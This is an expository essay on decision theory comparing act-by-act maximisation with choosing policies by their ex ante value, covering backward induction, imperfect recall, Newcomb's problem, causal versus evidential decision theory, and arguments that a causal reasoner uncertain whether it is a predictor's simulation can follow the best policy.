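# Maximising each decision versus choosing a policy by its overall effects

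## Acts, policies and the conditions under which they agree

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The standard advice is to take the option with the highest expected utility, but that leaves open what the options are. They can be single acts, which the agent compares afresh each time it has to choose, or policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation the agent might meet. The agent compares policies by everything that follows from having them.

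In most everyday decisions the two procedures lead to the same behaviour. They can lead to different behaviour when somebody predicts the agent's choice in advance, when other people adjust to how the agent behaves, when many agents reason alike, or when the effects of one person's small choices add up. Philosophers, economists and game theorists disagree about what to do in such cases. Understanding why the two procedures usually agree makes it much easier to see what has gone wrong when they don't.

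### Scoring an act and scoring a policy

An act is one thing the agent can do at one moment. Before acting, the agent may make an observation $o$ (a weather forecast, say) that bears on the state of the world $s$ (whether it will rain). The utility $u(a,s)$ is a number for how good the result is when the agent takes act $a$ in state $s$. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability, so the value of an act once the agent has seen $o$ is

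$$EU(a \mid o) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid o)\, u(a,s).$$

Act-by-act maximisation means waiting for the observation and then choosing the act for which this number is largest.

A policy $\pi$ assigns an act $\pi(o)$ to every observation that might arrive. (It can also assign a lottery over acts, which will not matter for now.) Its ex ante value is the expected utility of following it, judged before any observation comes in:

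$$V(\pi) = \sum_{o} P(o)\, EU(\pi(o) \mid o).$$

*Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) uses the example of someone planning a walk in the Lake District. Taking a waterproof gives a utility of 10 if it rains and 15 if it stays dry. Leaving it behind gives 5 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. The example has no probabilities, so this report assumes that the newspaper forecasts rain on 40% of days, and that rain follows 80% of those forecasts and 20% of forecasts of dry weather. For now, it ignores the price of the newspaper.

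A walker waits for the forecast before deciding whether to take a waterproof. If the forecast is rain, taking it is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11, and leaving it is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. If the forecast is dry, taking it is worth 14 and leaving it is worth 17. So the walker takes the waterproof when the forecast is rain and leaves it when the forecast is dry.

A walker who settles everything the night before has four policies to compare.

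| Policy | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| Take it whatever the forecast | 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 14 = 12.8 |
| Take it only if the forecast is rain | 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 17 = 14.6 |
| Take it only if the forecast is dry | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 14 = 11.6 |
| Leave it whatever the forecast | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 17 = 13.4 |

The policy with the highest ex ante value prescribes the same acts that the first walker chose. They agree because the ex ante value is a sum with one term for each observation, and the act $\pi(o)$ appears only in its own term. The walker can therefore improve the rainy-forecast term without changing the dry-forecast term, and maximising each term separately, as act-by-act maximisation does, maximises the sum. An observation with probability zero adds nothing to the sum, so ex ante value places no constraint on what the policy prescribes there. Choosing act by act also takes much less work,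 since ten possible forecasts would require only ten choices between two acts instead of a comparison of 1,024 policies.

The argument assumes that the agent may combine policies freely, following one after some observations and another after the rest. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) explicitly require this of the set of available rules and call it closure under pasting. Without it, the best available policy can require an act that is not the best one given what the agent has observed. For example, a walker in the Lake District who will only adopt a simple standing rule, "always" or "never" take a waterproof, should adopt "never", which is worth 13.4. But on a morning with rain in the forecast, taking the waterproof is worth 11 and leaving it 8, so the walker would rather break the rule.

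### Working backwards

Now suppose that buying the newspaper reduces the walker's utility by 1 unit. The walker first decides whether to buy it, and then what to pack. Backward induction solves such problems by starting with the final decisions. At each one, it calculates the expected utility of every option, selects the best, and replaces the decision with that option's value. The decisions just before these then become the final ones, and the process repeats until the first decision is solved.

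If the walker buys the paper, the best act yields 11 − 1 = 10 on a forecast of rain and 17 − 1 = 16 on a forecast of dry weather, so buying is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 16 = 13.6. Without the paper, the chance of rain is 44%, and the better act is to leave the waterproof at home, which is worth 13.4. The walker should therefore buy the paper, by a margin of 0.2. If the walker instead compares every complete policy in advance, including not buying, the same policy comes out best.

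The direction in which choices are evaluated matters, as another of Huntley and Troffaes's examples shows with a small addition. Someone can take scones now, or decline them and choose later between cake and ice cream. They like ice cream best, then scones, then cake, and their policy is "take the scones, and choose cake if it ever comes to that". Changing only the first act leads to cake, which is worse, and changing only the second makes no difference because that choice never comes up. No single change improves the policy, even though declining the scones and choosing ice cream would be better. Backward induction avoids this problem because it starts with the later choice and selects ice cream, as if the person had already declined the scones.

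Huntley and Troffaes call the underlying property subtree perfectness, meaning that the best plan for the later part of a problem is the same whether the agent considers that part alone or as part of a larger problem. Game theorists call it subgame perfection, which requires the players' policies to remain an equilibrium in every later part of the game. Engineers and computer scientists call it Bellman's principle of optimality, under which every tail of an optimal policy is optimal for the problem that remains. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats subgame perfection and Bellman's principle as a single requirement under different names.

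For an agent that forgets nothing, a policy has the highest ex ante value if and only if it is time consistent, meaning that at any point the agent actually reaches, no different policy for the remainder has a higher expected utility. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, already describe this result as well known. By a companion result, the "no single improvement" property, a policy is optimal if there is no decision point at which the agent, having reached it, would do better by changing only the act there. Analysing a problem piece by piece then gives the same answer as analysing it whole.

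### What the agreement rests on

The algebra above used probabilities and utilities that do not mention the policy. $P(o)$ was the chance of a forecast of rain, whatever the walker planned to do about it. If somebody can find out the policy and arrange matters accordingly, this is no longer true. The ex ante value becomes

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{o} P_{\pi}(o) \sum_{s} P_{\pi}(s \mid o)\, u(\pi(o),s),$$

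where the subscripts mark probabilities that vary with the policy. Changing what the policy prescribes after one observation can now alter the terms that belong to the others, and maximising term by term may miss the best total. So the agreement needs payoffs to depend on the agent only through the acts it actually takes. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) adopts a version of this as a formal assumption: the utility of taking act $a$ is the same whichever decision theory $d$ led the agent to it, or $U(a,d) = U(a)$. Huntley and Troffaes assume something similar, which they call act-state independence, and set the other cases outside their theorem.

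Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to behave, also normally assumes a fixed environment. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that when the environment is not fixed, programs that learn a value for each act may never settle on the best policy.

For the two approaches to agree, the agent must also remember what it knew and did earlier. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition. An information set is a group of situations that the agent cannot tell apart, and the agent has perfect recall if all the situations in each set share the same history of its own earlier information sets and acts. Suppose an agent without perfect recall turns left or right in the morning and again in the evening,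 by which time it has forgotten its morning turn. Two right turns are worth 2, two left turns are worth 1, and a mixture is worth 0. If its policy is to turn left both times, then in the morning it expects to turn left later, and in the evening it believes it turned left earlier. At either time, switching to right would reduce the expected value from 1 to 0, so each act is the best one given the other, even though a different policy would achieve 2. An agent that remembered its morning turn would repeat it in the evening, so backward induction would lead it to turn right both times.

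Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a problem with this structure. The difficulty arises because the agent changes only one act at a time. If it reconsidered both turns together in the morning, it would switch to right. The result about time consistency therefore does not strictly require perfect recall. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) describes a wider class of problems in which the agent forgets some things and time-consistent policies are still best, but notes that this does not hold for imperfect recall in general.

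Finally, the agent must have the same preferences when it acts as when it planned, and must have updated its beliefs in the right way. Ulysses is the classic example of changed preferences. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, he would most like to hear the sirens unbound and then sail home, but he foresees that their song will make him want to stay. If he takes that later choice into account, he can still use backward induction, which leads him to have the crew tie him to the mast. But he cannot carry out the policy that looks best from the start. Smaller changes in preference can cause the same problem. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that an agent with a fixed lifetime plans consistently, while one that always looks the same distance ahead does not. Suppose an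 agent cares only about today and tomorrow, and can collect 1 on Tuesday or wait and collect 5 on Wednesday. On Monday it plans to take the 1, because it does not yet care about Wednesday. On Tuesday it does, so it decides to wait for the 5.

As for beliefs, the agreement holds when an agent starts with one set of probabilities and updates them by conditional probability. Lim and Park study statistical rules that do not work this way, such as those that guard against the worst case over many possible states. They describe a drug regulator that publishes a rule for approving drugs, then sees trial data that satisfy the rule and rejects the drug anyway. This can happen even if nobody predicted the regulator's behaviour and its aims stayed the same, because the criterion used to pick the rule doesn't match the judgement the regulator would make after seeing the data. Some conflicts between plan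 and act are therefore side effects of planning by one standard and acting by another, rather than deep facts about policies.

### Three things people mean by "local"

Another name for act-by-act maximisation is local maximisation, and the word invites confusion because critics use it for three separate faults.

One mistake is to ignore later consequences. A walker who counted only today's costs would not buy the newspaper, since it costs 1 now and helps tomorrow. Act-by-act maximisation, as defined above, does count these consequences, because the value of buying the paper includes the better packing decision that it makes possible.

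Another is counting only causal consequences. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by its expected effects, while evidential decision theory (EDT) judges it by how good the outcome is expected to be, given that the agent chooses it. Everitt and colleagues describe the difference using a hidden state $s$ that the act cannot affect. EDT weights each possible state by $P(s \mid a)$, its probability given the act, while CDT uses $P(s)$. In their example, a parasite makes people ill and fond of cats, and somebody hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant but is a sign of infection, so under EDT the agent should not pet it. Under CDT the agent should, because petting the kitten does not cause infection.

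Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), in this form, both compare single acts. Whether to count only causal effects is therefore a separate question from whether to evaluate acts or policies, and an agent can combine either answer to the first with either answer to the second. When Everitt and colleagues extended the theories to sequences of choices, they found one natural version of CDT and two of EDT, one that treats only the next act as evidence and one that treats the whole future policy as evidence.

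The remaining fault is treating one case as if it stood alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites the philosopher Warren Quinn on people who like to eat but also care about their looks. One more bite gives them pleasure and makes no visible difference, but very many bites make a visible difference. Foresight does not obviously solve this. If taking this bite doesn't affect whether they take later ones, then taking it is still better, even counting all its consequences, but the same reasoning applies to every bite.

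### When a disagreement is really about policies

An act's consequences include other people's reactions to it, so many apparent arguments for policies are only arguments for looking ahead. Suppose a shopkeeper can overcharge a regular customer by 5, but the customer will notice and take away business worth 2 a week for the next ten weeks. Overcharging yields 5 − 20 = −15, so a shopkeeper who maximises act by act will not do it, even without a policy of honesty.

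Now suppose people can tell from the shopkeeper's manner whether he would overcharge a stranger, and most of them stay away if he would. One day a stranger comes in who will never return or talk to anyone about the visit. Overcharging this stranger brings a net gain of 5, including any later reactions. The shopkeeper's loss came earlier, from being someone who would overcharge, and he would have suffered it even if no stranger had ever come in. The two procedures therefore disagree in this case. A rough test is whether the same acts would have had the same payoff if they had come from a different rule. The payoff from the regular customer would have been the same, but the payoff from the people who stayed away would have changed.

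Judged ex ante, choosing among policies can never do worse than maximising each act separately. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) define a policy as a map from observations to actions. They observe that an agent choosing among policies can always behave as an act-by-act maximiser would, while the reverse is not true. This is hard to dispute, since act-by-act behaviour is itself one of the available policies. But it does not show that a shopkeeper should still care about ex ante value once the stranger is at the counter.

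Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor decides how much money to put in a box by forecasting whether the agent will take only that box, violates the condition on payoffs most plainly. The same condition fails when threats or offers reach only agents with certain policies, and such an agent may have to act after learning that following its policy will leave it worse off. Repeated games are a mixed case. Much of what happens in them is ordinary reaction to past acts, and an agent can treat the other players as part of its surroundings as long as their policies stay fixed. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this is no longer legitimate once the others are learning and changing too. Among agents who follow the same rule, one agent's act need not cause the others' acts but is correlated with them, so the probabilities shift with the policy. Within a single life, the problem is more often that preferences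 are unstable or that each choice is judged in isolation. Even when every condition holds, the best policy can be too hard to compute because there are too many situations to plan for, and where memory fails, the agent also can't simplify the problem by solving for one act at a time.

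## Newcomb's problem: when the payoff depends on a prediction

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. Box 1 contains $1,000, and Box 2 contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only Box 2 ("one-boxing"). The being has already predicted the choice. It put $1 million in Box 2 if it expected the agent to one-box, and left Box 2 empty if it expected the agent to two-box or choose at random. The agent knows all this, and nobody changes the contents afterwards.

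The walker's plans in the Lake District did not affect the chance of rain. In Newcomb's problem, the chance that Box 2 is full depends on the agent's policy, so maximising each decision is no longer guaranteed to lead to the same choices as following the best policy.

People tend to find the answer obvious but disagree about what it is. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) includes Nozick's account of the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers. Of these readers, 89 would take only Box 2, 37 would take both, and 22 rejected the set-up or proposed to cheat. In a 2020 survey, professional philosophers leaned the other way, with 39% favouring two boxes and 31% favouring one.

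### What each policy is worth

Suppose the predictor is right with probability $p$, whichever choice the agent makes. A one-boxer finds the million with probability $p$. A two-boxer is sure of $1,000 and also gets the million if the predictor was wrong, which has probability $1-p$. So the ex ante values, in dollars, are

$$V(\text{one}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p, \qquad V(\text{two}) = 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p).$$

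One-boxing comes out ahead when $2{,}000{,}000\,p > 1{,}001{,}000$, which means when $p > 0.5005$.

| Accuracy of the predictor | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 75% | $750,000 | $251,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Nozick's predictor is almost certainly right, but one-boxing has the higher expected payoff even with a much less accurate predictor. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses a predictor that is right 75% of the time, which makes the expected payoff of one-boxing about three times that of two-boxing. This calculation assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. Nozick pointed out that without this assumption, the accuracy needed to favour one-boxing would be different.

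It also assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxing has the higher value when the probability that Box 2 is full given one-boxing exceeds the probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, since $1,000 is a thousandth of $1 million. A good track record doesn't guarantee any difference between these probabilities. If 90% of people two-box, a predictor who always predicts two-boxing is right 90% of the time and never puts money in Box 2. An agent facing that predictor should take both boxes on any theory.

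### Two ways to score an act

The ex ante values compare policies. An agent standing in front of the boxes has to compare acts, and here, as with the kitten, causal and evidential decision theory give different scores. Let $s$ be the state of Box 2, full or empty. Then

$$EU_{\text{EDT}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(a,s), \qquad EU_{\text{CDT}}(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

Gallow writes in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed* that evidential decision theory favours the act that brings the best news about the world, while causal decision theory favours the act that does most to improve it.

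With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT assigns $990,000 to one-boxing and $11,000 to two-boxing. These are also the ex ante values, because the agent learns nothing between adopting a policy and carrying it out. But EDT scores single acts, and it can recommend an act that differs from what the best policy prescribes when the agent does learn something in between.

Let $q$ be the agent's probability that Box 2 is full. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ and two-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000$. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of $q$, so the agent doesn't need to estimate $q$. An agent who is confident of taking both boxes will have a very low $q$ and will expect to leave with about $1,000, but this doesn't change which act scores higher.

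Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, express the causal view through conditionals of the form "if I were to do this, then that would happen". According to Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), one-boxers are convinced by a different kind of conditional. They reason that if they take one box they *will* be millionaires, because people who take one box nearly always are. Two-boxers reason instead that if they *took* only one box they *would* be $1,000 poorer than they will be after taking both. Both conditionals are true of a typical two-boxer, and the dispute is about which should guide the choice.

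### The case for taking both boxes

The argument for two boxes doesn't depend on the details of causal decision theory. It needs only the table of payoffs.

| | Box 2 is full | Box 2 is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only Box 2 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in each column, so decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing. Nozick illustrates this by supposing that the far side of Box 2 is transparent and that somebody has been looking into it for a week. Whatever this person sees, they know that the agent would get more by taking both boxes. The philosopher James Joyce gives a version without boxes. On Friday, a psychologist pays $1 million into the agent's bank account if he predicts that the agent will refuse a $1,000 bill. On Monday, he stops the agent and offers the bill. It is hard to see how refusing it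 could increase the amount paid in on Friday.

Many of *Scientific American*'s readers objected that dominance is a reliable guide only when the probabilities of the columns don't depend on the act. This is a reasonable rule to propose. It would be silly for a student to skip studying for an exam on the grounds that they will either pass or fail, and would be happier not having studied either way. Nozick had considered the rule and rejected it because of cases like the following.

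A man knows that his father was one of two people. One of them died young from an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency to become a scholar. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball. Suppose that 80% of people who choose graduate school carry the gene, compared with 20% of those who choose baseball. Suppose also that early death lowers utility by 100 units and that, apart from the disease, the academic life is worth 10 units more than baseball. Scoring the acts by conditional probability gives 10 − 80 = −70 for graduate school and −20 for baseball. So he chooses baseball to avoid the disease, even though his choice is only evidence about who his father was and can't change whether he inherited the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild".

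The case is a serious problem for anyone who one-boxes merely because the conditional probabilities differ. But defenders of EDT have a good reply, the tickle defence. The gene presumably works by making people want to be scholars. The man already knows that he wants to be one, which is evidence that he has the gene. Once he has taken that into account, going to graduate school gives him no further evidence, so the two conditional probabilities are equal and EDT also favours graduate school. José Luis Bermúdez, in the collection that Gallow reviews, extends this defence to Newcomb's problem. He argues that in realistic cases an agent can obtain all the available information about the prediction before choosing, after which EDT and CDT agree on two-boxing.

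I doubt that this settles the original problem, since Nozick's predictor may know things about the agent that the agent cannot find out. But it does show that the gene case and the box case can have different answers. Nozick warned against settling a hard case by pointing to an easy one that resembles it, because whatever makes the easy case easy might also be a reason to decide the two cases differently.

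### If two-boxers are right, why are they poorer?

One-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. If the aim is to get money, this looks like strong evidence that two-boxers are doing something wrong. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that someone who expects to take both boxes can justify doing so only by the aim of getting more than they would get if they one-boxed, and that this aim is not intelligible.

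Two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up richer. Nozick notes that two-boxers fully expect to get only $1,000, though some one-boxers accuse them of trying to outwit the predictor. Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. A two-boxer faced an empty Box 2 and chose $1,000 over nothing, while a one-boxer faced a full one and turned down an extra $1,000. As he put it, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper likewise concluded that a good enough predictor who wants to reward irrational people can make them rich. Lewis preferred to say "pre-rewarded", since nobody thinks that the irrational choice causes the reward.

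On this view, comparing average wealth confuses what different groups of people receive with what one individual would receive from each option. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner's column, criticised one-boxers for this. It is a bit like noticing that first-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, and buying a first-class ticket to become rich. The analogy is imperfect, because a ticket bought for this reason is a poor predictor of wealth, while the being in Newcomb's problem would remain accurate.

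*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives an example in which bad reasoning is rewarded. Someone receives a prize every time they sincerely believe the conclusion of a fallacious argument. It might be worth acquiring this habit, but the arguments would be no better for it. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, pays for a predicted act regardless of the reasoning that leads to it, so an agent could qualify by one-boxing on a whim or out of loyalty to a theory. The causal reply still holds despite this difference, because it rests mainly on the fact that the million is in place or absent before the agent does anything.

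Lewis wanted to know whether one-boxers had to accept his moral too, that is, whether a predictor could also make people poor for following EDT. He imagined a predictor that announces a new policy of leaving the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standards. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the probabilities that Box 2 is full given one-boxing and two-boxing, respectively.

- If $P_1 < P_2 + 0.001$, EDT condemns one-boxing, so the predictor rewards it. But then $P_1$ is about 1 and $P_2$ about 0.
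- If $P_1 > P_2 + 0.001$, EDT condemns two-boxing, so the predictor rewards that. But then $P_1$ is about 0 and $P_2$ about 1.
- If $P_1 = P_2 + 0.001$, EDT condemns neither choice and the predictor never leaves the million. But then both probabilities are 0.

Each case is contradictory, so no predictor could carry out the policy. Announcing a large reward for an act is enough to make EDT favour that act. Lewis concluded that the argument about wealth ends in a standoff. Two-boxers can still think that the one-boxers' money proves nothing. One-boxers can still disagree, because on their own theory they will never knowingly be in the two-boxers' position.

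Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the one-boxers' success doesn't vindicate EDT because it doesn't generalise. If both boxes are transparent and the predictor is as accurate as before, someone who follows EDT can see what Box 2 contains. Taking both boxes then brings no bad news, so they take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves Box 2 empty. People who follow EDT therefore end up as poor as people who follow CDT, while people whose policy is to take one box even when they can see the contents end up rich. This doesn't contradict Lewis's proof, which concerns what agents expect at the moment of choice. By then, the agent can see that Box 2 is empty and can't change that.

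Greene argues that the two sides are imagining different experiments. In one, the researcher varies the act while the predictions stay fixed, and subjects who take both boxes get $1,000 more than they would have by taking one. In the other, the researcher varies the decision theory that subjects follow, and the predictor examines them before filling the boxes. Subjects whose theory favours one-boxing then earn about $1 million, while those whose theory favours two-boxing earn about $1,000. Both results are causal, since the theory a subject follows affects what the predictor does.

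I find this more helpful than asking which group is rational. The wealth of one-boxers is good evidence about which policy to have when the predictor makes its prediction, but much weaker evidence about what to do afterwards, unless an agent has some further reason to act on the policy that was best to have.

### Why the date of a commitment matters

Causal decision theorists can sensibly accept that being a one-boxer has advantages and say that people should become one before the predictor scans them. Suppose the agent can sign a contract on Sunday that makes two-boxing ruinously expensive, the predictor scans the agent's brain on Monday, and the agent chooses on Friday. With a 99% accurate predictor, signing raises the expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000 by ordinary causation, because the contract changes what the scan will find. Under causal decision theory, the agent should therefore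 pay up to $979,000 to sign it.

On Tuesday the scan is over, so signing the same contract would only commit the agent to giving up $1,000. Several of Gardner's correspondents reasoned along these lines. They would try to settle on one-boxing if the predictor acted after they had started thinking about the problem, and would take both boxes otherwise. Some hoped to intend to one-box and then switch at the last minute, but Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor.

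So the policy that a causal decision theorist would have committed to in advance can be either one-boxing or two-boxing, depending on how far in advance they commit. Cooper and colleagues give an extreme example, in which the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth. No commitment the agent makes during their life can affect the prediction, so CDT favours committing to two-boxing at every age. For CDT to favour committing to one-boxing, the agent would have to choose their own genes before birth. The evidential ex ante value favours one-boxing throughout, because it measures how well agents with each policy do on average. Cooper and colleagues use this version, and it is what "ex ante value" means in the calculations above.

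It also matters whether the agent makes one decision or two. Gallow discusses a case in which an agent has to drink from one of two vials. An evil genius has poisoned the one she predicted the agent would choose, and her predictions are 60% reliable. For a tiny fee, the agent can let a coin toss decide, and the genius can't predict the toss. Letting the coin decide carries a 50% risk of death, and choosing without it carries a 60% risk.

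Suppose the agent must first decide whether to pay for the coin, and will pick a vial later if they don't. Under CDT they should pay, because they treat their later pick as an observer would, as a future event that tends to coincide with poison. Now suppose they must choose between the left vial, the right vial and the coin all at once. If they think they are equally likely to pick either vial, each has a 50% chance of containing the poison. The coin offers the same odds and costs money, so under CDT they should not pay for it.

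Joyce defends both verdicts. Gallow, a self-described lapsed causal decision theorist, is unconvinced, because in both versions the agent has yet to pick a vial and will pick in a way that is biased towards poison. I agree that this is uncomfortable. An agent who considers correlations when evaluating future choices but ignores them when evaluating present ones will sometimes change its mind just because the time to choose has come.

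### The possibility of being the simulation

Some writers have argued that a causal decision theorist can take only Box 2 without giving up causal decision theory. Perhaps the predictor is so accurate because it runs a detailed simulation of the agent, shows the simulated agent two simulated boxes, and observes the choice. If the simulation is good enough, an agent looking at two boxes can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation.

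Suppose the agent gives each possibility a credence of one half and cares about how much money the real person gets. If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real Box 2. If the agent is the real person, one-boxing loses $1,000. The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

$$0.5 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times \$1{,}000 = \$499{,}500.$$

Any credence above 1 in 1,001 of being the simulation makes one-boxing better, so the argument holds even for credences far below one half.

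This is ordinary causal reasoning by an agent who doesn't know where they are. The agent never counts an act in one place as evidence about an act in another. But the argument relies on the simulated agent caring about the real one. If both are selfish, and the predictor deletes the simulated agent as soon as it has chosen, the simulated agent gains nothing either way. Only the possibility of being real then affects the decision, and it favours taking both boxes.

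The argument also seems to depend on how the predictor works. A predictor who forecasts choices from DNA, or by interviewing the agent's friends, doesn't obviously create anything that the agent could be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps the agent should identify with the prediction anyway. If behaviour alone determines what counts as "me", then a process that is sure to give the same answer as the agent might qualify. I'm not sure why a committed two-boxer would accept such a large claim about personal identity.

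If the predictor is imperfect, the agent also has to judge how likely it is to be a simulation. Cooper and colleagues model the 75% predictor as tossing a coin. On heads, the predictor fills Box 2 at random, and on tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box according to the simulated choice. An agent facing the boxes might therefore be the real person after heads, the real person after tails, or the simulation after tails. A view called halfing keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 and splits it evenly between the last two situations, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. A rival view, thirding, gives each of the three situations a probability of 1/3. Philosophers developed both views for the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes either once or twice, depending on a coin toss, without remembering any earlier waking.

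One-boxing has the higher expected value for both, by $249,250 for the halfer and about $332,667 for the thirder. If Box 1 contained $400,000 instead, one-boxing would still be the better policy, worth $750,000 ex ante against $650,000 for two-boxing. But the halfer would calculate the advantage of one-boxing as 0.25 × $1,000,000 − 0.75 × $400,000 = −$50,000 and take both boxes. The thirder would get about +$66,667 and take one. So for causal reasoning to agree with the best policy, the agent needs the right beliefs about where they might be, as well as the suspicion that they are in a simulation.

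### Why thirding gives the right answer

To see why thirding works, let the agent's policy be to one-box with probability $r$, and let $F(r)$ be the probability that Box 2 is full as a result. With the original $1,000 in Box 1, the ex ante value is

$$V(r) = 1{,}000{,}000\,F(r) + 1{,}000\,(1-r).$$

If the predictor always runs one perfect simulation, then $F(r) = r$ and each unit increase in $r$ raises the value by $999,000. Dividing this by the two copies of the agent, one real and one simulated, gives $499,500, the same advantage that the causal reasoner found. For the 75% predictor, $F(r) = 0.25 + 0.5r$, so the slope is $499,000. Dividing this by the expected number of copies, 1.5, gives $332,667, the thirder's figure.

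The same thing happens whenever all the dependence on the agent's policy comes from exact copies. A general form of thirding makes the agent's credence in each situation proportional to the expected number of copies in it. The causal advantage of an act is then proportional to the slope of the ex ante value in the direction of that act. No small change to the best policy can increase that value, so no single act looks better to the causal reasoner than what the policy already prescribes. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that the best policy always passes this test.

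Passing the test doesn't mean that it is the only policy to do so. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations, looks at what the majority do, and acts on this with probability 5/6 and against it with probability 1/6. This gives a formula that Cooper and colleagues use in a different example:

$$F(r) = \tfrac{1}{6} + 2r^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}r^3.$$

An agent who always two-boxes gets $167,667 on average, and one who nearly always one-boxes gets about $833,333. Yet an agent who expects to two-box has no causal reason to change. If they are one of the simulations, the other two will outvote them, so one-boxing would make no difference. If they are real, one-boxing loses $1,000. The forgetful agent who turned left twice had the same problem.

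Under the voting rule, an agent who is certain to one-box in all three simulations could switch in one of them without changing the majority. The best policy is therefore to two-box about once in 4,000 times. This gains only a few cents, but it is the only policy close to certain one-boxing that a causal reasoner with these beliefs would be content to follow.

### How far the argument extends

Cooper and colleagues ask whether something like this is possible for every problem where parts of the world depend on the agent's policy. They call $F$ a dependence function and prove results for progressively less well-behaved versions of it.

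The easiest case is a dependence function that a finite number of simulations can reproduce exactly. Each simulation delivers one act, so the predictor sees only a sample of acts and not the underlying probabilities. Cooper and colleagues show that such a reproduction is possible if and only if $F$ can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients, where the probabilities of all the acts count as separate variables. In all of these problems, a causal reasoner with thirding beliefs could follow the best policy.

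Some simple functions don't qualify. For example, a predictor working from a sample of simulations can't fill Box 2 with probability $4r(1-r)$, which would make the box certain to be full if the agent one-boxes half of the time and certain to be empty if the agent always two-boxes. An agent who one-boxes half of the time might still two-box in every simulation, producing the same sample as an agent who always two-boxes. The predictor would have to fill the box for the first agent and leave it empty for the second, even though the samples are identical.

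If $F$ is merely continuous, meaning that small changes in the policy never make it jump, a predictor can still approximate it by running more and more simulations. As the approximation improves, the best policies for the approximate problems get closer to the best policies for the real one, and a causal reasoner could follow the best policy in each approximate problem. But with a sufficiently odd series of approximations, many inferior policies can also appear in the limit.

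For differentiable functions, which have a well-defined slope everywhere, Cooper and colleagues no longer need approximations. The causal reasoner considers only small departures from the policy it expects to follow, so its beliefs only need to match how the world responds to those departures. One construction uses simulations whose number and design vary with the policy. Another, called Generalised Generalised Thirding, uses no simulations. In it, the agent's credence that it is a particular part of the world increases with how often that part acts and with how much weight that part's response to the agent's policy requires. With either construction, a causal reasoner could follow any policy that is best ex ante.

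These are only existence results. A causal reasoner could also follow any other policy from which no small change brings an immediate improvement. In one of Cooper and colleagues' own examples, this includes the worst policy available, because the slope of the payoff is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Cooper and colleagues also work backwards, saying openly that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies. They give someone who doubts that they might be part of a predictor's thinking no independent reason to change their mind.

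The proofs also assume that everything depending on the agent randomises afresh each time it acts, and Cooper and colleagues show that they need this assumption. They can't drop continuity in general either. Suppose someone gives the agent a bottle of wine. A day earlier, a predictor poisoned it if the agent's policy gave any positive probability to drinking it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. If the agent drinks with probability $r$, the ex ante value is $-100r$, so the best policy is never to drink.

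An agent who expects to follow this policy can be sure the wine is safe. If they are the real agent, drinking it would gain 1. If they are somehow part of the predictor, nothing they do matters, because the real agent won't drink the wine. Drinking therefore looks better overall, and the agent can't remain content with the best policy.

Cooper and colleagues prove that causal reasoning can never support leaving the bottle alone, however the agent's beliefs are adjusted, as long as those beliefs meet two modest conditions. First, the agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and must think that its choice makes that copy more likely to make the same choice. Second, it must give no credence to situations that its policy rules out.

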